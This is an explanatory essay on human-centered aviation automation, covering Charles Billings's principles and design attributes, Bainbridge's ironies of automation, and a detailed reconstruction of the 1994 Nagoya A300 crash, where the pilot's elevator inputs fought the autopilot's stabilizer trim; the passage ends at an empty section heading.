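# Human-centered automation in aviation: from Billings's principles to joint cognitive systems and learned systems

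## What did cockpit automation do, and why did it need a design philosophy?

Cockpit automation is the equipment that steers, navigates and monitors an aircraft for its pilots. Hiram Maxim patented a stabilizing device in 1891, before the first powered flight, and in 1933 Wiley Post flew alone around the world with an autopilot holding his aircraft in pitch, roll and yaw. By the end of the 1980s, digital computers could control an airliner's attitude and thrust from takeoff to the landing roll, and two pilots did work that had once taken three.

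Human-centered automation is a school of design that developed in response. Its adherents want automation to help a human operator who stays in command and responsible for the outcome. Charles Billings, a researcher at NASA's Ames Research Center, set out the idea in *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* (1991), a report for cockpit designers, airlines and pilots. A team at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, also worked on the problem in the 1990s, as did the cognitive systems engineers around David Woods and Erik Hollnagel, who study people and machines as one working unit. Their questions also apply to flight controllers that learn their behavior from data.

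### From cruise to approach

On a twin-engined airliner of about 1990, at 35,000 feet and a little over a hundred miles from its destination, the pilots watch while automation flies the aircraft. The autopilot moves the control surfaces on the wings and tail, and the autothrottle sets the engine thrust. Both get their targets from the flight management system (FMS), a computer into which the pilots entered the route before departure, using a small screen and keyboard between the seats. The FMS combines that route with a navigation database (32,500 points in the McDonnell Douglas MD-11) and a performance model of the aircraft to compute where to turn, how fast to fly and where to start down. A yaw damper, which runs all the time, uses the rudder to stop the aircraft swinging from side to side.

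When an Airbus A320 reaches the computed start of its descent, it does not start down until a pilot acts. This is management by consent, in which automation acts only after the human agrees, and Billings knew of no earlier example in aircraft. On some other types, a pilot could set the lower altitude in advance and the aircraft would start down by itself. That is closer to management by exception, in which automation acts unless the human objects.

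Suppose the pilot chooses the simplest kind of descent, at idle thrust. The autothrottle reduces the engines to idle and keeps them there. The autopilot controls airspeed by lowering the nose if the aircraft is slow and raising it if the aircraft is fast, and the aircraft descends at whatever rate results. Then the air traffic controller asks for a new heading and a steadier descent. The pilot sets the heading and a vertical speed of, say, 1,500 feet per minute on the mode control panel, a row of knobs and buttons at the top of the instrument panel. The autopilot now holds the rate of descent with the elevators, the hinged surfaces on the tail, and the autothrottle takes over airspeed, adding or removing thrust to hold it.

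A table in the Flight Safety Foundation's *FSF ALAR Briefing Note 1.2* (2000), a training document on approach and landing accidents, shows which system controls airspeed. The autopilot holds airspeed when the autothrottle is holding a fixed thrust, and the autothrottle holds airspeed when the autopilot is holding a vertical speed, an altitude or an approach path. Each of these settings is a mode, which determines the system's target and how it responds to a given input. A gust that slows the aircraft makes the nose drop in one mode and the engines speed up in another, though the airspeed display looks the same in both.

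Closer to the airport, the pilot selects an approach mode, and the autopilot follows two radio beams, a localizer for direction and a glide slope for height. Once the runway is in sight, the pilot may disconnect the autopilot and fly by hand. The flight director, a set of bars on the attitude display, still shows how much to pitch and roll to get back onto the beams. The autothrottle may also stay on, setting the thrust while the pilot steers.

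Even when a pilot flies an A320 by hand, computers move the control surfaces in response to electrical signals from the sidestick, an arrangement called fly-by-wire. This let the designers add envelope protection, functions that keep the aircraft within set limits of speed, attitude and load. The A320 has hard limits on bank, pitch and angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air), which the pilot cannot exceed with the sidestick unless the crew switches off parts of the flight control computers. The MD-11 has soft limits, which a pilot can override by pulling harder.

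Billings saw a real dispute here about authority, the power to decide and carry out an action. A hard limit guards against a pilot's mistake, but in a rare emergency the pilot might need everything the structure and engines can give, or slightly more than their rated limits. A designer who sets a hard limit has decided years earlier that the pilot can't exceed it. Billings conceded that such emergencies are so rare that it is hard to find data to settle the dispute.

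### Less hand-flying, more to keep track of

Billings sorted this equipment into three kinds. Control automation flies the aircraft and runs its fuel, hydraulic and electrical systems; it includes the autopilot, autothrottle and yaw damper. Information automation includes the map displays, engine displays and warnings that pilots use to tell where they are and what is wrong. Billings took these two terms from Delmar Fadden of Boeing and added a third, management automation, which mainly means the FMS. The pilot sets goals for the whole flight, and the FMS directs the other equipment to meet them.

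He also drew the pilot's work as a set of nested control loops. In the inner loop, the pilot or the automation corrects the aircraft's attitude from moment to moment. The intermediate loop holds a heading, altitude or speed by setting the inner loop's target attitude. The outer loop follows the route by supplying the target headings, altitudes and speeds. The loops differ in bandwidth, which is roughly how often they need correction. Attitude needs continuous attention, a heading needs it every so often, and the route needs it perhaps a few times an hour.

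Engineers automated flying in stages, starting with basic control. Early autopilots kept the wings level, later ones held a heading and an altitude, and the FMS took over the route. Each step relieved the pilot of fast, repetitive manual work but also put another machine between the pilot and the control surfaces, with its own displays to read and its own state to remember. A pilot who hand-flies a turn has to look at the attitude display and the heading, but making the same turn through the FMS requires knowing which mode is active, what the next point on the route is, whether the typed change went in correctly, and how the new distance will affect the descent calculation. The MD-11's FMS spread its information over 50 screen pages, in branching menus. A study Billings cites found that another FMS of that generation had several times as many page sequences as the manufacturer had planned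 for.

Weather, air traffic control and the airline's dispatchers also place new demands on these loops, most of all near the airport. Billings called it a paradox that automation may lower workload in cruise, when there is little to do, and raise it in climb and descent, when there is already a lot. Rudisill, in *Crew/Automation Interaction in Space Transportation Systems*, a later NASA review of the same experience, attributes the increase mainly to reprogramming. Pilots told researchers it was often easier to switch the automation off than to retype a route while flying an approach, and Billings reports that an appreciable number preferred to leave the FMS alone below 10,000 feet. This left them free to watch for other traffic, but they lost the computer's record of the altitude restrictions ahead.

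Billings thought the evidence did not show whether the FMS was a mistake, because most reports of trouble did not distinguish a function that engineers should never have automated from a sensible one with a bad keyboard and screen. He put the FMS complaints in the second group.

### Whether to automate at all

A decade earlier, in *Flight-Deck Automation*, Earl Wiener of the University of Miami and Renwick Curry of NASA Ames had asked the more basic question of whether engineers should automate cockpit functions. Wiener and Curry (1980) took it as given that engineers could now automate almost any of them. They also took the industry's reasons for automating seriously. Microprocessors were cheap, investigators attributed more than half of accidents to human error, and jet fuel had risen from about 38 cents a gallon in 1978 to 70 cents by the end of 1979. For one large airline, a 3 percent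 fuel saving could have meant 23 percent more profit.

They doubted the assumption that automation removes human error. Their strongest counterexample was a device that automatically feathers a failed propeller, which is meant to keep a hurried pilot from shutting down the wrong engine. In 1979 a false activation led a crew to shut down the wrong engine, and the aircraft went into the Pacific. People still have to set the equipment up, interpret its alarms and notice when it stops working. Alarms are also automation in their account, because a machine has taken over the monitoring, and the Boeing 747 already had 455 warnings and caution alerts.

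They then went through the control loops of a typical flight one by one, much as Billings later would. Nobody wants to do the yaw damper's job, which is mostly too fast for a human. They predicted that the captain would keep decisions such as diverting to another airport, for reasons of software cost, legal liability and social pressure as much as ability. People disagreed about the functions in between. For a landing in poor visibility, one camp wanted to project flight data into the pilot's forward view so that the pilot could fly the approach, and another wanted the pilot's hands off the controls all the way to the runway.

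Wiener and Curry suspected that cockpit automation had already passed its optimum, but the selected accidents, brief incident reports and interviews they used did not compare more automated aircraft with less automated ones. Their evidence on fading skills was also limited. An airline training manager wrote to them that good first officers, after only eight or nine months on the highly automated Lockheed L-1011, had become passive when they moved to the older Boeing 707, and that his airline had doubled part of their training. But Wiener and Curry found no accident in which investigators had named lost flying skill as a factor, and they noticed that many pilots already switched off the autopilot occasionally to stay in practice.

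The British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge supplied the theory in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which was mainly about chemical plants and power stations and used the flight deck as a side example. She starts with a designer who regards the operator as unreliable and tries to remove as much of the operator's work as possible by automating whatever can be specified. The human is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, which may be an arbitrary collection and will include the hard ones.

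Automation usually leaves people with two duties, watching the automation and taking over when it fails. Bainbridge thought this arrangement made people bad at both. Laboratory studies of vigilance had found that after about half an hour, even a motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention on a display where little happens. Also, if the computer was given the job because it decides faster and takes more factors into account than a person, the person cannot check its decisions as it makes them and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

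Taking over is worse, because manual skill and the ability to recall how the system works both decay without use. The operator also lacks a current picture of events. Bainbridge mentions plant operators who came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but an operator who must act at once has no time for that. Something is probably wrong when the operator takes over, so the job calls for more skill and a lighter load than usual. She concluded that the most successful automatic systems, which need a human least often, may need the most spending on training. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) restates her argument and adds that an unskilled monitor would not even know what to look for.

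Part of her argument is stronger for aircraft, since a crew cannot shut down an aircraft in the air the way an operator can often shut down a plant. But two of her remedies are available to pilots, who can fly by hand on an ordinary working day and practice in simulators, and this weakens other parts of the argument. Her paper describes mechanisms that give good reason to expect trouble when automation hands control back, but it does not estimate how often that trouble outweighs the errors automation prevents.

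### A good safety record, and a complaint

Despite these worries, the airline safety record by 1991 was reassuring. Billings reports that accident rates in US air transport had stayed level or fallen during ten years of service by highly automated two-pilot aircraft. He saw no evidence that flying had become less safe and some evidence that it had become safer. The clearest gain came from information automation. After ground proximity warning systems entered airliners in 1975, accidents in which crews flew a sound aircraft into terrain fell sharply. The newest types, such as the A320 and MD-11, had made too few flights for a firm judgment of their safety.

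Regulators had approved all of these aircraft, too. Before an airline can put a new model into service, the manufacturer must obtain type certification, a regulator's approval of the design under airworthiness rules. The manufacturer shows that the design complies through analysis, ground tests and flight tests, and the approval then covers every aircraft built to that design. Significant later changes need separate approval. Certification also sets the minimum crew, so an aircraft certified for two pilots could fly without a third crew member.

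Billings argued that automation needed a philosophy because the totals concealed a contrary trend. Several accidents and a larger number of incidents had involved the interaction between crews and automation. In some the equipment had failed, while in others it had worked as designed but in a mode that did not suit the situation. He thought most of these events were preventable, and traffic growth made prevention urgent. Forecasters expected 75 percent more passengers by the end of the twentieth century, and if flights grew at the same rate, an unchanged accident rate would produce 75 percent more accidents.

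Certification could not settle how to divide work between the crew and the automation, because very different designs passed. Douglas designed the MD-11 to reconfigure most of its own systems after a fault, and its chief of operations for the aircraft described the strategy toward the pilot as "don't tell him, do it." Boeing's 757 and 767 displayed the fault and left the crew to handle it with a checklist. Billings doubted that there was one best way to automate a cockpit, and variety is not in itself a defect. But an airline choosing between these designs had no agreed basis for preferring either.

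In 1989 a task force of the Air Transport Association, which represented the US carriers, put automation first in a national plan for improving safety through human factors. According to the plan, the industry had thought it appropriate through the 1970s and early 1980s to automate as much as possible. Incidents and accidents had since called that into question, and the fundamental concern was "the lack of a scientifically based philosophy of automation" for deciding which tasks should go to the machine and which to the pilot. NASA was already moving in the same direction. The stated goal of the research program behind its *Aviation Safety/Automation Program Conference*, held in October 1989, was human-centered automation for flight crews and air traffic controllers.

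Billings says the association's plan was a large part of his motivation for the report. He also adopted its premise that people would continue to manage and direct the aviation system, and that automation should therefore assist them.

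## What did Billings mean by human-centered automation?

Billings defined human-centered automation as "automation designed to work cooperatively with human operators in the pursuit of stated objectives." Automation in this sense is a tool, one of a pilot's resources along with the other crew member, the people on the radio and the pilot's own skill. He allowed that the tool might have some intelligence, and might even learn a task and then do it independently under the pilot's direction.

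A fully manual aircraft falls outside Billings's definition because it has no automation. A fully autonomous one also falls outside it, "by definition" as he put it, because people have no critical role once they have designed it. An aircraft flown from the ground still counts because it has a pilot. So does an airliner whose yaw damper runs all day without anyone's attention, because only that component is autonomous and a pilot commands the aircraft.

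Billings's case for keeping a human in command depends more on his judgment of the computers of 1991 than on this definition, which can't show that a pilotless airliner is a bad idea. He wrote that people can reason under uncertainty and handle failures that designers did not foresee, while computers could do so only in narrow, well-understood domains and might never match human flexibility. One such failure occurred in 1989, when the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 failed catastrophically and the aircraft lost all three of the hydraulic systems that powered its flight controls. The crew got it as far as Sioux City, Iowa, where it crashed during an attempted landing and 111 of the 296 people aboard died. Investigators later concluded from simulator trials that the damaged aircraft could fly but could not have landed successfully, and they praised the crew.

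### The chain of principles

Billings's principles start from the premise that pilots are responsible for the safety of the flight, and so must be in command. To command they must be involved, and to be involved they must be informed. They must also be able to monitor the automation, which therefore has to be predictable. The automation must also monitor the pilots, and each must have information about the other's intent. Most of these principles are sensible, but hardly any follows from the one before without an extra assumption.

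US regulations give the pilot in command essentially unlimited authority to match the pilot's responsibility, and Billings treated the link between authority and responsibility as axiomatic. The link rests on a principle of fairness, that people should not have to answer for outcomes they cannot control. But a legislature could also satisfy that principle by making manufacturers answer for whatever the pilot cannot override. His second argument for pilot command, which does not depend on the law, is that automation fails, digital equipment fails in unpredictable ways, and someone has to notice, correct the effects and continue the flight. This argument holds only if pilots with full authority save more flights than they lose. Billings supported that assumption with cases such as Sioux City but did not attempt a count.

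Command requires involvement only if a person who has withdrawn from a task cannot get back into it in time. A ship's captain can be asleep and still in command, because there is an officer on the bridge and usually time to wake the captain. But a pilot who has withdrawn from flying the aircraft often can't get back into it in time. In 1985 a China Airlines 747 was at 41,000 feet, about 300 miles from San Francisco, when its outer right engine lost power. The autopilot, which could not use the rudder, held the left wing down to compensate while the aircraft slowed. When the captain disconnected the autopilot, the aircraft rolled right and fell to 9,500 feet, losing 10 or 11 feet of its left horizontal stabilizer. Billings thought the crew had been too remote from what the autopilot was doing.

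It also matters what the pilot is involved in. In 1972, everyone in the cockpit of an Eastern Air Lines L-1011 near Miami was working on a suspected landing gear fault. Light pressure on the control wheel had apparently switched off the autopilot's altitude hold, and the aircraft descended into the Everglades, killing 99 people. That crew was focused on the wrong problem, and the China Airlines captain was preoccupied with his engine. The principle therefore has to mean involvement in the flight path first, and Billings did warn against letting "a welter of detail" absorb the pilot. He also expected pilots to resent and evade any task whose only purpose was to check that they were still there.

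Involvement requires information almost by definition, but a pilot may not take in what a display shows. In 1990 the crew of an Indian Airlines A320 approaching Bangalore let the speed fall 25 knots below the normal approach speed, even though the airspeed was on the screens in front of them, and the aircraft crashed short of the runway. More displays would not necessarily have helped. Experiments that Billings cites found that pilots ask for everything that might be relevant, even when it adds to their workload. He considered too much information at least as dangerous as too little.

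Billings's principle that pilots must be "able to monitor" the automation is mostly about equipment. Critical functions usually run on two or three computers that check one another, and most aircraft of the time alerted the pilots only when the computers disagreed or failed badly enough to disrupt the function. Billings wanted pilots to have continuous information about the automation as well as the aircraft. But his reasoning also requires people to be good at using that information, and Bainbridge had already given reasons to doubt that they are.

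Predictability comes next because a pilot usually detects a fault by comparing what the automation does with what it should do. Billings therefore wanted pilots to know the full range of allowable behavior and to treat anything else as a fault. Correct behavior can still look wrong. On some high-performance aircraft, the autopilot climbed toward the selected altitude so fast that pilots doubted it would level off. They stepped in to slow the climb, which switched off an altitude capture function that had been working properly. An independent monitor can also detect faults, and Billings wanted both methods on critical systems.

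The principle that a machine should monitor the pilot rests on the premise that people make mistakes, not on the pilot's being in command. In 1987 a Northwest Airlines crew took off from Detroit without extending the flaps and slats, the wing surfaces that provide extra lift at low speed. They had not used the checklist that would have caught the error, the takeoff warning did not sound, and 154 people died. Billings thought crews had come to depend on such warnings, which designers had meant as a backup. Designers could add a warning for the failure of each warning, but the new one could fail too, and so on without end. A machine also cannot distinguish a pilot's decision to do nothing from a failure to act.

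Billings was wary of letting the monitor forbid actions, since that would reduce the pilot's authority. Pilots had twice shut off the fuel to both engines of an airliner soon after takeoff, thinking they were operating the electronic engine controllers. He suggested that the aircraft should require confirmation before carrying out such a command.

The principle about intent follows from monitoring in both directions, because a monitor can recognize a mistake only in relation to a goal. Pilots normally communicate their goal by filing a flight plan and entering it in the FMS, and controllers communicate theirs by issuing a clearance. These methods are less reliable in an emergency. One study Billings cites found that handling an in-flight emergency led to a further problem in about a third of cases, most commonly involving other aircraft. He thought shared intentions would have prevented some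 of these problems. This assumes that the crew has settled on an intention and that the machine can detect it. The MD-11 was already designed to infer its pilots' intentions in certain phases of flight and adjust the aircraft and engines accordingly.

### Five pairs of attributes

Billings also listed ten attributes that automation should have. He arranged them in pairs, as Delmar Fadden had suggested, because strengthening one attribute in a pair may weaken the other.

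*Accountable* automation can explain its actions when the pilot asks. An old autopilot had little to explain because it acted only on immediate instructions, but a flight computer that changes a climb to save fuel has used some discretion, and the pilot may want to know why. Sometimes there is no time to explain, so a collision avoidance system points out nearby traffic before it advises a maneuver. *Subordinate* automation takes command only in situations defined in advance, and even then the pilot can easily countermand it.

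*Predictable* automation behaves as the pilot expects from experience, and *adaptable* automation changes its behavior with the circumstances. In an incident reported in 1976, the pilot of a wide-body airliner was landing with the autopilot in a mode called control wheel steering. In that mode, moving the control column commands a rate of change instead of moving the control surfaces directly. Just above the runway, the aircraft seemed to hang in the air, its nose rose to 14 degrees, and the tail struck the ground. Nobody had noticed that the autopilot was still engaged. Some airlines have since disabled this mode on new aircraft, giving pilots fewer options in order to make the automation more predictable.

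*Comprehensible* automation is simple enough to understand, or comes with a simplified model that the pilot can use. *Flexible* automation suits many pilots and conditions, but pilots must learn each option it adds. Military studies had found that pilots of advanced strike aircraft rarely used more than a few of the available attack modes, and became extremely good at those. Billings wanted to keep a range of options but give pilots more help using them, such as several levels of assistance, as personal computers offered, or a cassette that set up the cockpit to each pilot's preferences. His definitions of *flexible* and *adaptable* are hard to tell apart, and he admitted that the attributes overlap.

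The next pair is *dependable* and *informative*. Pilots might need no information about perfectly dependable automation, but no such automation exists. Yet each added piece of information is one more that pilots may miss or that may be wrong. For example, a more sensitive ground proximity warning catches more real hazards but also gives more false alarms, and pilots who have heard many false alarms may ignore a true one. Engineers can add logic to filter out the false alarms, but the added complexity makes the system less reliable. Billings thought it might be wiser to leave out even a badly wanted function until it was dependable.

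An *error-resistant* design makes errors hard to commit, and an *error-tolerant* one catches the errors that still occur or limits their effects. For example, if a pilot types a west longitude between two east longitudes, the FMS could flag the entry before the aircraft turns the wrong way.

### The MD-11's automatic reconfiguration

When a hydraulic pump fails on an MD-11, computers called aircraft system controllers rearrange the system around the fault, and the pilots receive an alert. They can clear it by calling up a diagram of the system, but they don't need to hurry because the controllers have already acted. The pilots can return to manual operation and reverse the change, though Billings notes that they are not encouraged to do so.

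The design is fairly accountable because the diagram shows what happened, though only afterward. It is only weakly subordinate, because pilots can countermand the controllers but don't have to consent before they act. Billings classed this as autonomous operation, in which a system follows its designers' instructions and requires nothing from the crew. But Douglas avoided fully automating any step that would irreversibly affect the aircraft's ability to complete the flight.

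An engineer who knows the rules can predict what the controllers will do, but a pilot who has never met that fault may not be able to. The controllers adapt to the failure, and the manual setting gives the crew some flexibility. How well pilots understand the result is less certain, and Billings warned that a simple interface over a complex system may hide trouble that appears only in a difficult emergency. The system was still too new for anyone to judge its dependability, though it did inform the crew through the alert and the diagram. It resists one kind of error very well, because a hurried pilot does not need to reach for a switch and so cannot choose the wrong one. But if the controllers do the wrong thing, the crew has to notice afterward, when the alert makes the matter seem closed. Billings left open whether such a system should act autonomously, pending experience with the aircraft.

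Billings's ten attributes do not decide between Douglas's and Boeing's designs. Douglas could have claimed most of them for the MD-11, and Boeing could have said the same of its decision to leave faults to the crew. The obvious objection to the scheme is that the attributes conflict, and Billings gave no way to measure them or to decide how much of one to give up for another. He said that automation with many of these attributes may still be a failure. The only sure check he knew of was to have pilots of differing skill operate the complete system, in flight or in simulation. Such testing is expensive and often happens late in development, when the manufacturer is under pressure to certify and deliver the aircraft.

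Billings replied that compromises must favor keeping the human in the loop, so that a pilot will be there when needed. He also gave a rough order of priority, in which the attributes that keep a pilot informed, such as accountability and comprehensibility, come first because command depends on information. This helps with some designs, such as the MD-11, where it favors asking the crew before reconfiguring a system, at least when there is time. But having a rule for settling conflicts doesn't mean that it settles them well. A pilot in the loop can make a mistake that the automation would have avoided, and by Billings's own figure human error contributes to roughly two-thirds of airline accidents.

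Billings also put the burden of proof entirely on the designers of automation that bypasses its operators. They would have to prove conclusively that it had no inadequacies and would not fail before the industry considered it. No designer could prove that about any machine, or about a pilot. Researchers could run a fairer test by comparing which of two arrangements leads to fewer bad outcomes when crews face the same simulated failures.

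### What the guidelines rule out

Billings commits himself to more in his guidelines than in his attributes. One guideline is that control automation must never fail silently. If an autopilot stops working in steady flight, the aircraft may carry on with no immediate change and nobody flying it. This is why disconnecting an autopilot normally sets off both a light and a sound. Even that may not be enough, since the Eastern crew did not hear the alert for leaving their altitude. It is harder to decide what to tell pilots about fault-tolerant equipment, which engineers design to keep working after a partial failure. Billings thought that whether pilots should be told when one of three computers drops out might depend on how much redundancy was left. He didn't want them to take an unlit panel as proof that the equipment was working, because the light itself might have failed.

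Another guideline limits the automation's authority. The automation should not be able to stall the aircraft, exceed its speed limit or fly it into the ground without explicit instructions from the pilot, "and possibly not then." In 1979 an Aeromexico DC-10 was climbing out of Frankfurt on autopilot, quite possibly in a mode that held its rate of climb but did not protect its airspeed. It slowed to 226 knots, 15 knots below the speed at which the airflow begins to shake the aircraft, and stalled at 29,800 feet. The crew recovered and flew on to Miami, where an inspection showed that parts of both outboard elevators were missing. Billings also objected to engine controllers that cut an overspeeding engine back to idle regardless of whether the other engines were running.

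Under the same guideline, automation should either prevent the pilot from selecting a potentially unsafe automatic mode or warn that the mode may be hazardous and explain why. Prevention takes the decision away from the pilot, so even here Billings accepted that designers might sometimes have to overrule the person in command.

Billings argued for soft limits, which would let pilots exceed an aircraft's normal operating limits when safety requires it. He thought designers should prevent this only for "truly compelling reasons." One incident report described a wide-body airliner that needed an abrupt turn at 50 degrees of bank to avoid a collision. In several other cases, pilots exceeded the legal limits on load, and nearly all of those aircraft survived, though with damage. Billings claimed that hard limits would have made these maneuvers impossible.

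He also drew on a comparison of fighter aircraft in which the American F-16 had hard limits, while the Soviet MiG-29 and Su-27 let the pilot go further, with handling gradually getting worse. Mikoyan's chief test pilot said the Soviet approach took more effort but got more from the aircraft and pilot together, though he admitted that an air force might not prefer it. Airliners don't need to outturn an enemy, but they may occasionally need violent evasive action.

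Billings states the guideline more confidently than his evidence supports. Whether a hard limit would have blocked a particular maneuver depends on where the designer sets it. He cites aircraft that survived, but he doesn't list accidents that a hard limit would have prevented. He also doesn't say what would count as a compelling reason for a hard limit. He does show that a designer who removes the pilot's last margin should have to justify it, and that a soft limit can give some protection without removing that margin.

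Billings was more tentative about management by consent, which he presented as an attractive option that needed research. If an aircraft waits for approval before each new phase of flight, the pilots know what it is about to do and can stop it. Management by exception, by contrast, allows them to do very little for hours. But consent has to be informed, and a pilot who presses the same button on every flight may stop thinking about it. Billings admitted that nobody yet knew how to keep consent from becoming perfunctory.

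Consent also works best when doing nothing is safe. If an A320's pilots forget to approve the descent, the aircraft stays at its cruising altitude, which gives them time to notice. Pilots heading for a mountain don't have that time. Billings accepted that automation might act alone in some predefined emergencies. He expected designers to propose this for ground proximity, traffic and windshear systems, but left open whether to permit it.

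### Artificial intelligence in 1991

Billings called artificial intelligence an exciting promise "whose bounds we do not yet understand." He expected intelligent systems to reach the cockpit slowly, after long evaluation in places where safety mattered less, and to begin with non-critical jobs such as managing an electronic library. He preferred systems that offered options rather than made decisions, because pilots would come to rely on a decision system that was usually right, and a poor decision might be much harder to spot than a malfunctioning pump. Requiring the pilot's consent was one way to moderate their influence.

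He also thought that decision-making systems should probably not be adaptable, because adapting would make them less predictable. Captains already fly with inexperienced copilots who learn on the job, but he expected them to trust a machine less because its inner workings were less clear. This seems to conflict with his definition, which allows for a tool that learns. He may have meant that learning was acceptable in a tool with a limited task but unwise in one that made decisions, though he didn't make that distinction.

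### The 1996 memorandum and the 1997 book

The 1991 report considered air traffic control only where it affected the aircraft. Billings (1996), in *Human-Centered Aviation Automation*, extended the principles and guidelines to automation for controllers. He also diagnosed more sharply what had gone wrong in the incidents and the few serious accidents, and traced the problems to the automation's complexity, coupling, autonomy and opacity. In his 1997 book, *Aviation Automation*, he repeated the diagnosis and added that other fast-changing fields had the same problems. Billings kept the 1991 wording of his definition.

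Complexity makes automation hard to understand, and makes its workings hard to recall when the pilot needs to explain what it is doing. Coupling means that a change in one part alters the behavior of another. Autonomy is the ability to act for long periods without new human instructions, and opacity means that people cannot see what the automation is doing or why. At Bangalore, the captain under instruction had switched off his flight director, but the check captain's was still on, and the autothrottle stayed in idle descent mode as long as either one was on. According to Billings, the check captain pointed this out, and a protective function later added power automatically, but too late.

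Three of the four terms correspond to attributes from 1991. Complexity makes automation less comprehensible, autonomy can make it less subordinate, and opacity makes it less informative. Coupling had no matching attribute, though Billings had already warned about modes that interact. Coupling is also easier to check than most of the attributes, because an engineer can list which modes depend on which others.

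Also in 1997, Billings presented the principles at a workshop on intelligent human-machine systems, in an address that *Pitfalls of Automation* (2011) lists as a plenary talk called "Issues Concerning Human-Centered Intelligent Systems." He now formally set out the reasoning behind them for human-machine systems in general. He started from the premise that humans are responsible for outcomes. If one accepts this, he said, it is axiomatic that humans must be in command, and the other principles follow as corollaries.

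The labels are loose, since an axiom does not follow from a premise, and the step from responsibility to command still needs the assumption about fairness. But Billings made some of the content more exact. Command now meant full authority and the means to intervene constructively. People needed to know when a machine was working properly as well as when it had failed. Every intelligent agent in the system, human or machine, had to know what the others intended. Some aircraft by then had ten modes for changing altitude, several of which depended on other modes. Billings also pointed out that a programmer could remove the pilot's authority over a system with a line or two of code.

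## What happens when pilots and automation command opposite things?

Billings wanted the pilot's command to prevail over the automation's. In several accidents and near-accidents, neither prevailed because the pilot controlled one surface on the tail while the automation moved another in the opposite direction. The best documented case is the crash of a China Airlines Airbus A300-600 at Nagoya, Japan, on April 26, 1994. The fullest account is the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996) by Japan's Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission, based on the flight data and voice recorders.

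### The last 100 seconds at Nagoya

The first officer was flying the approach by hand, at night and in good weather. At about 1,070 feet he accidentally triggered the go lever, which sits just below the knob of the thrust lever. Pilots use the go lever to start a go-around, in which they abandon the landing and climb away. It moves in the same direction as fingers closing around the thrust lever, so the commission thought a pilot could trigger it by accident in normal flying. Triggering it changed the flight director to go-around mode and increased the thrust.

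The captain told the first officer that he had triggered the lever and should disengage it. The first officer pushed the control column forward to get back down to the glide slope, but the aircraft leveled off at about 1,040 feet. Thirteen seconds after the slip, one of the pilots engaged both autopilots. Neither pilot mentioned it on the voice recording, and the commission could not determine who did it. The crew may have meant to select the landing mode and let the autopilots recapture the glide slope. But the flight director was still in go-around mode, so the autopilots engaged in that mode too and commanded a climb.

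The first officer kept pushing the control column, which moved the elevators nose-down, while the autopilots moved the horizontal stabilizer, the much larger surface that carries the elevators, nose-up. In about 18 seconds the stabilizer went from 5.3 to 12.3 degrees nose-up, close to its limit. The first officer had also reduced thrust, and for a while the aircraft descended, so pushing seemed to be working. The captain, who was probably watching the runway, told him to push down. Three times the voice recorder picked up a sound that was probably the trim switch, which pilots normally use to move the stabilizer. The switch has no effect while an autopilot is engaged.

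At 44 seconds the first officer disconnected the autopilots, then told the captain, "I still cannot push it down." This left the stabilizer where it was. The aircraft was slowing and its angle of attack was rising. At 52 seconds a protective function called alpha floor automatically increased the thrust to prevent a stall, in which the wing meets the air too steeply to produce enough lift. But an A300's engines hang below its wings, so extra thrust also pushes the nose up. Six seconds later the captain took control and pushed the column all the way forward, but the nose still rose. He briefly cut the thrust, then gave up on landing and applied power for a go-around.

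The aircraft climbed steeply, lost speed and stalled, with its nose at one point more than 52 degrees above the horizon. The stall warning sounded for two seconds and then stopped, apparently because the airspeed had fallen below 75 knots and the computer no longer treated its angle-of-attack reading as valid. The aircraft peaked at about 1,730 feet, then dived into the ground beside the runway, 100 seconds after the slip with the go lever. Of the 271 people aboard, 264 died.

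### Elevator against stabilizer

Pilots use the elevators for quick corrections. For longer periods, they trim the aircraft by setting the stabilizer, which moves slowly and balances the aircraft so that they don't have to keep pushing or pulling on the column. An autopilot also trims, and if the aircraft stays off the commanded path, it moves the stabilizer further to bring the aircraft back. At Nagoya, the autopilot added more nose-up trim the longer the first officer pushed on the column.

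On the A300-600, the stabilizer and elevators together have about three times the area of the elevators alone, and a degree of stabilizer has considerably more effect than a degree of elevator. The stabilizer had moved 7 degrees nose-up. When alpha floor acted, the nose was still rising even with the elevators at 9.9 degrees nose-down. Losing speed then made the imbalance worse, because the force on a control surface varies with the square of airspeed, while the engines' nose-up push does not shrink in the same way. At 115 knots, the elevators had about two-thirds of the power they had at 140 knots ((115/140)² ≈ 0.67).

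In most modes, a force of about 15 kilograms on the column would have disconnected the autopilot. Go-around mode and the last part of an automatic landing were exceptions, possibly because an unwanted disconnection close to the ground is itself dangerous. In those modes, a hard push made a mechanical limiter separate the autopilot's motor from the elevators. The pilot then controlled the elevators, while the autopilot stayed engaged and still controlled the stabilizer. Regulators required an override of this kind so that a pilot could overpower a faulty autopilot. It would have done that well for a moment or two, but it was a poor way to fly an approach.

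The manual did not make this clear. It described the override as protection against abnormal autopilot behavior, but it also included a caution against opposing the autopilot in these modes. The commission noted that a pilot who suspected a malfunction could read this as both recommending and prohibiting the override. The captain may also have expected the A300-600 to behave like the Boeing 747s he had flown, or he may have confused the override with a different A300-600 function, which does let a pilot help the autopilot capture the glide slope by pressing on the controls.

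Leaving go-around mode was not easy either. The crew had to select both a new vertical mode and a new lateral mode, and pressing the landing mode button selected neither. If a pilot changed only the vertical mode, "GO AROUND" disappeared from the display although part of the function remained active. The captain read the mode correctly and reminded the first officer of it twice after the autopilots engaged, but the two pilots did not know the procedure for leaving it or understand what it was doing to the tail.

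Airbus originally designed the A300-600 to sound a warning during prolonged stabilizer movement. British regulators asked for less of this noise during automatic landings, and Airbus disabled the warning whenever the autopilot was in command. To notice the movement, the crew had to see the position indicators on the center pedestal or the trim wheels turning beside them in a dark cockpit. The commission believed that a continuous warning would have led the crew to check the system.

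A trim warning might have helped the crew at Nagoya, but an incident at Paris Orly five months later gives some reason for doubt. The captain of an A310 was flying an approach by hand with the autothrottle on. The aircraft was 2 knots too fast for its flap setting, and the automation changed modes by itself and increased thrust. The crew did not recognize the mode change. The pilot held the column forward while trimming the stabilizer nose-up, and the trim warning sounded for 10 seconds. The nose reached 59 degrees, the aircraft stalled, and the crew recovered at 830 feet. The Orly pilot was moving the stabilizer himself, so the warning may have surprised him less than it would have surprised the crew at Nagoya. Even so, a loud and accurate warning did not stop the Orly crew from putting the aircraft badly out of trim.

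### Earlier incidents and an available fix

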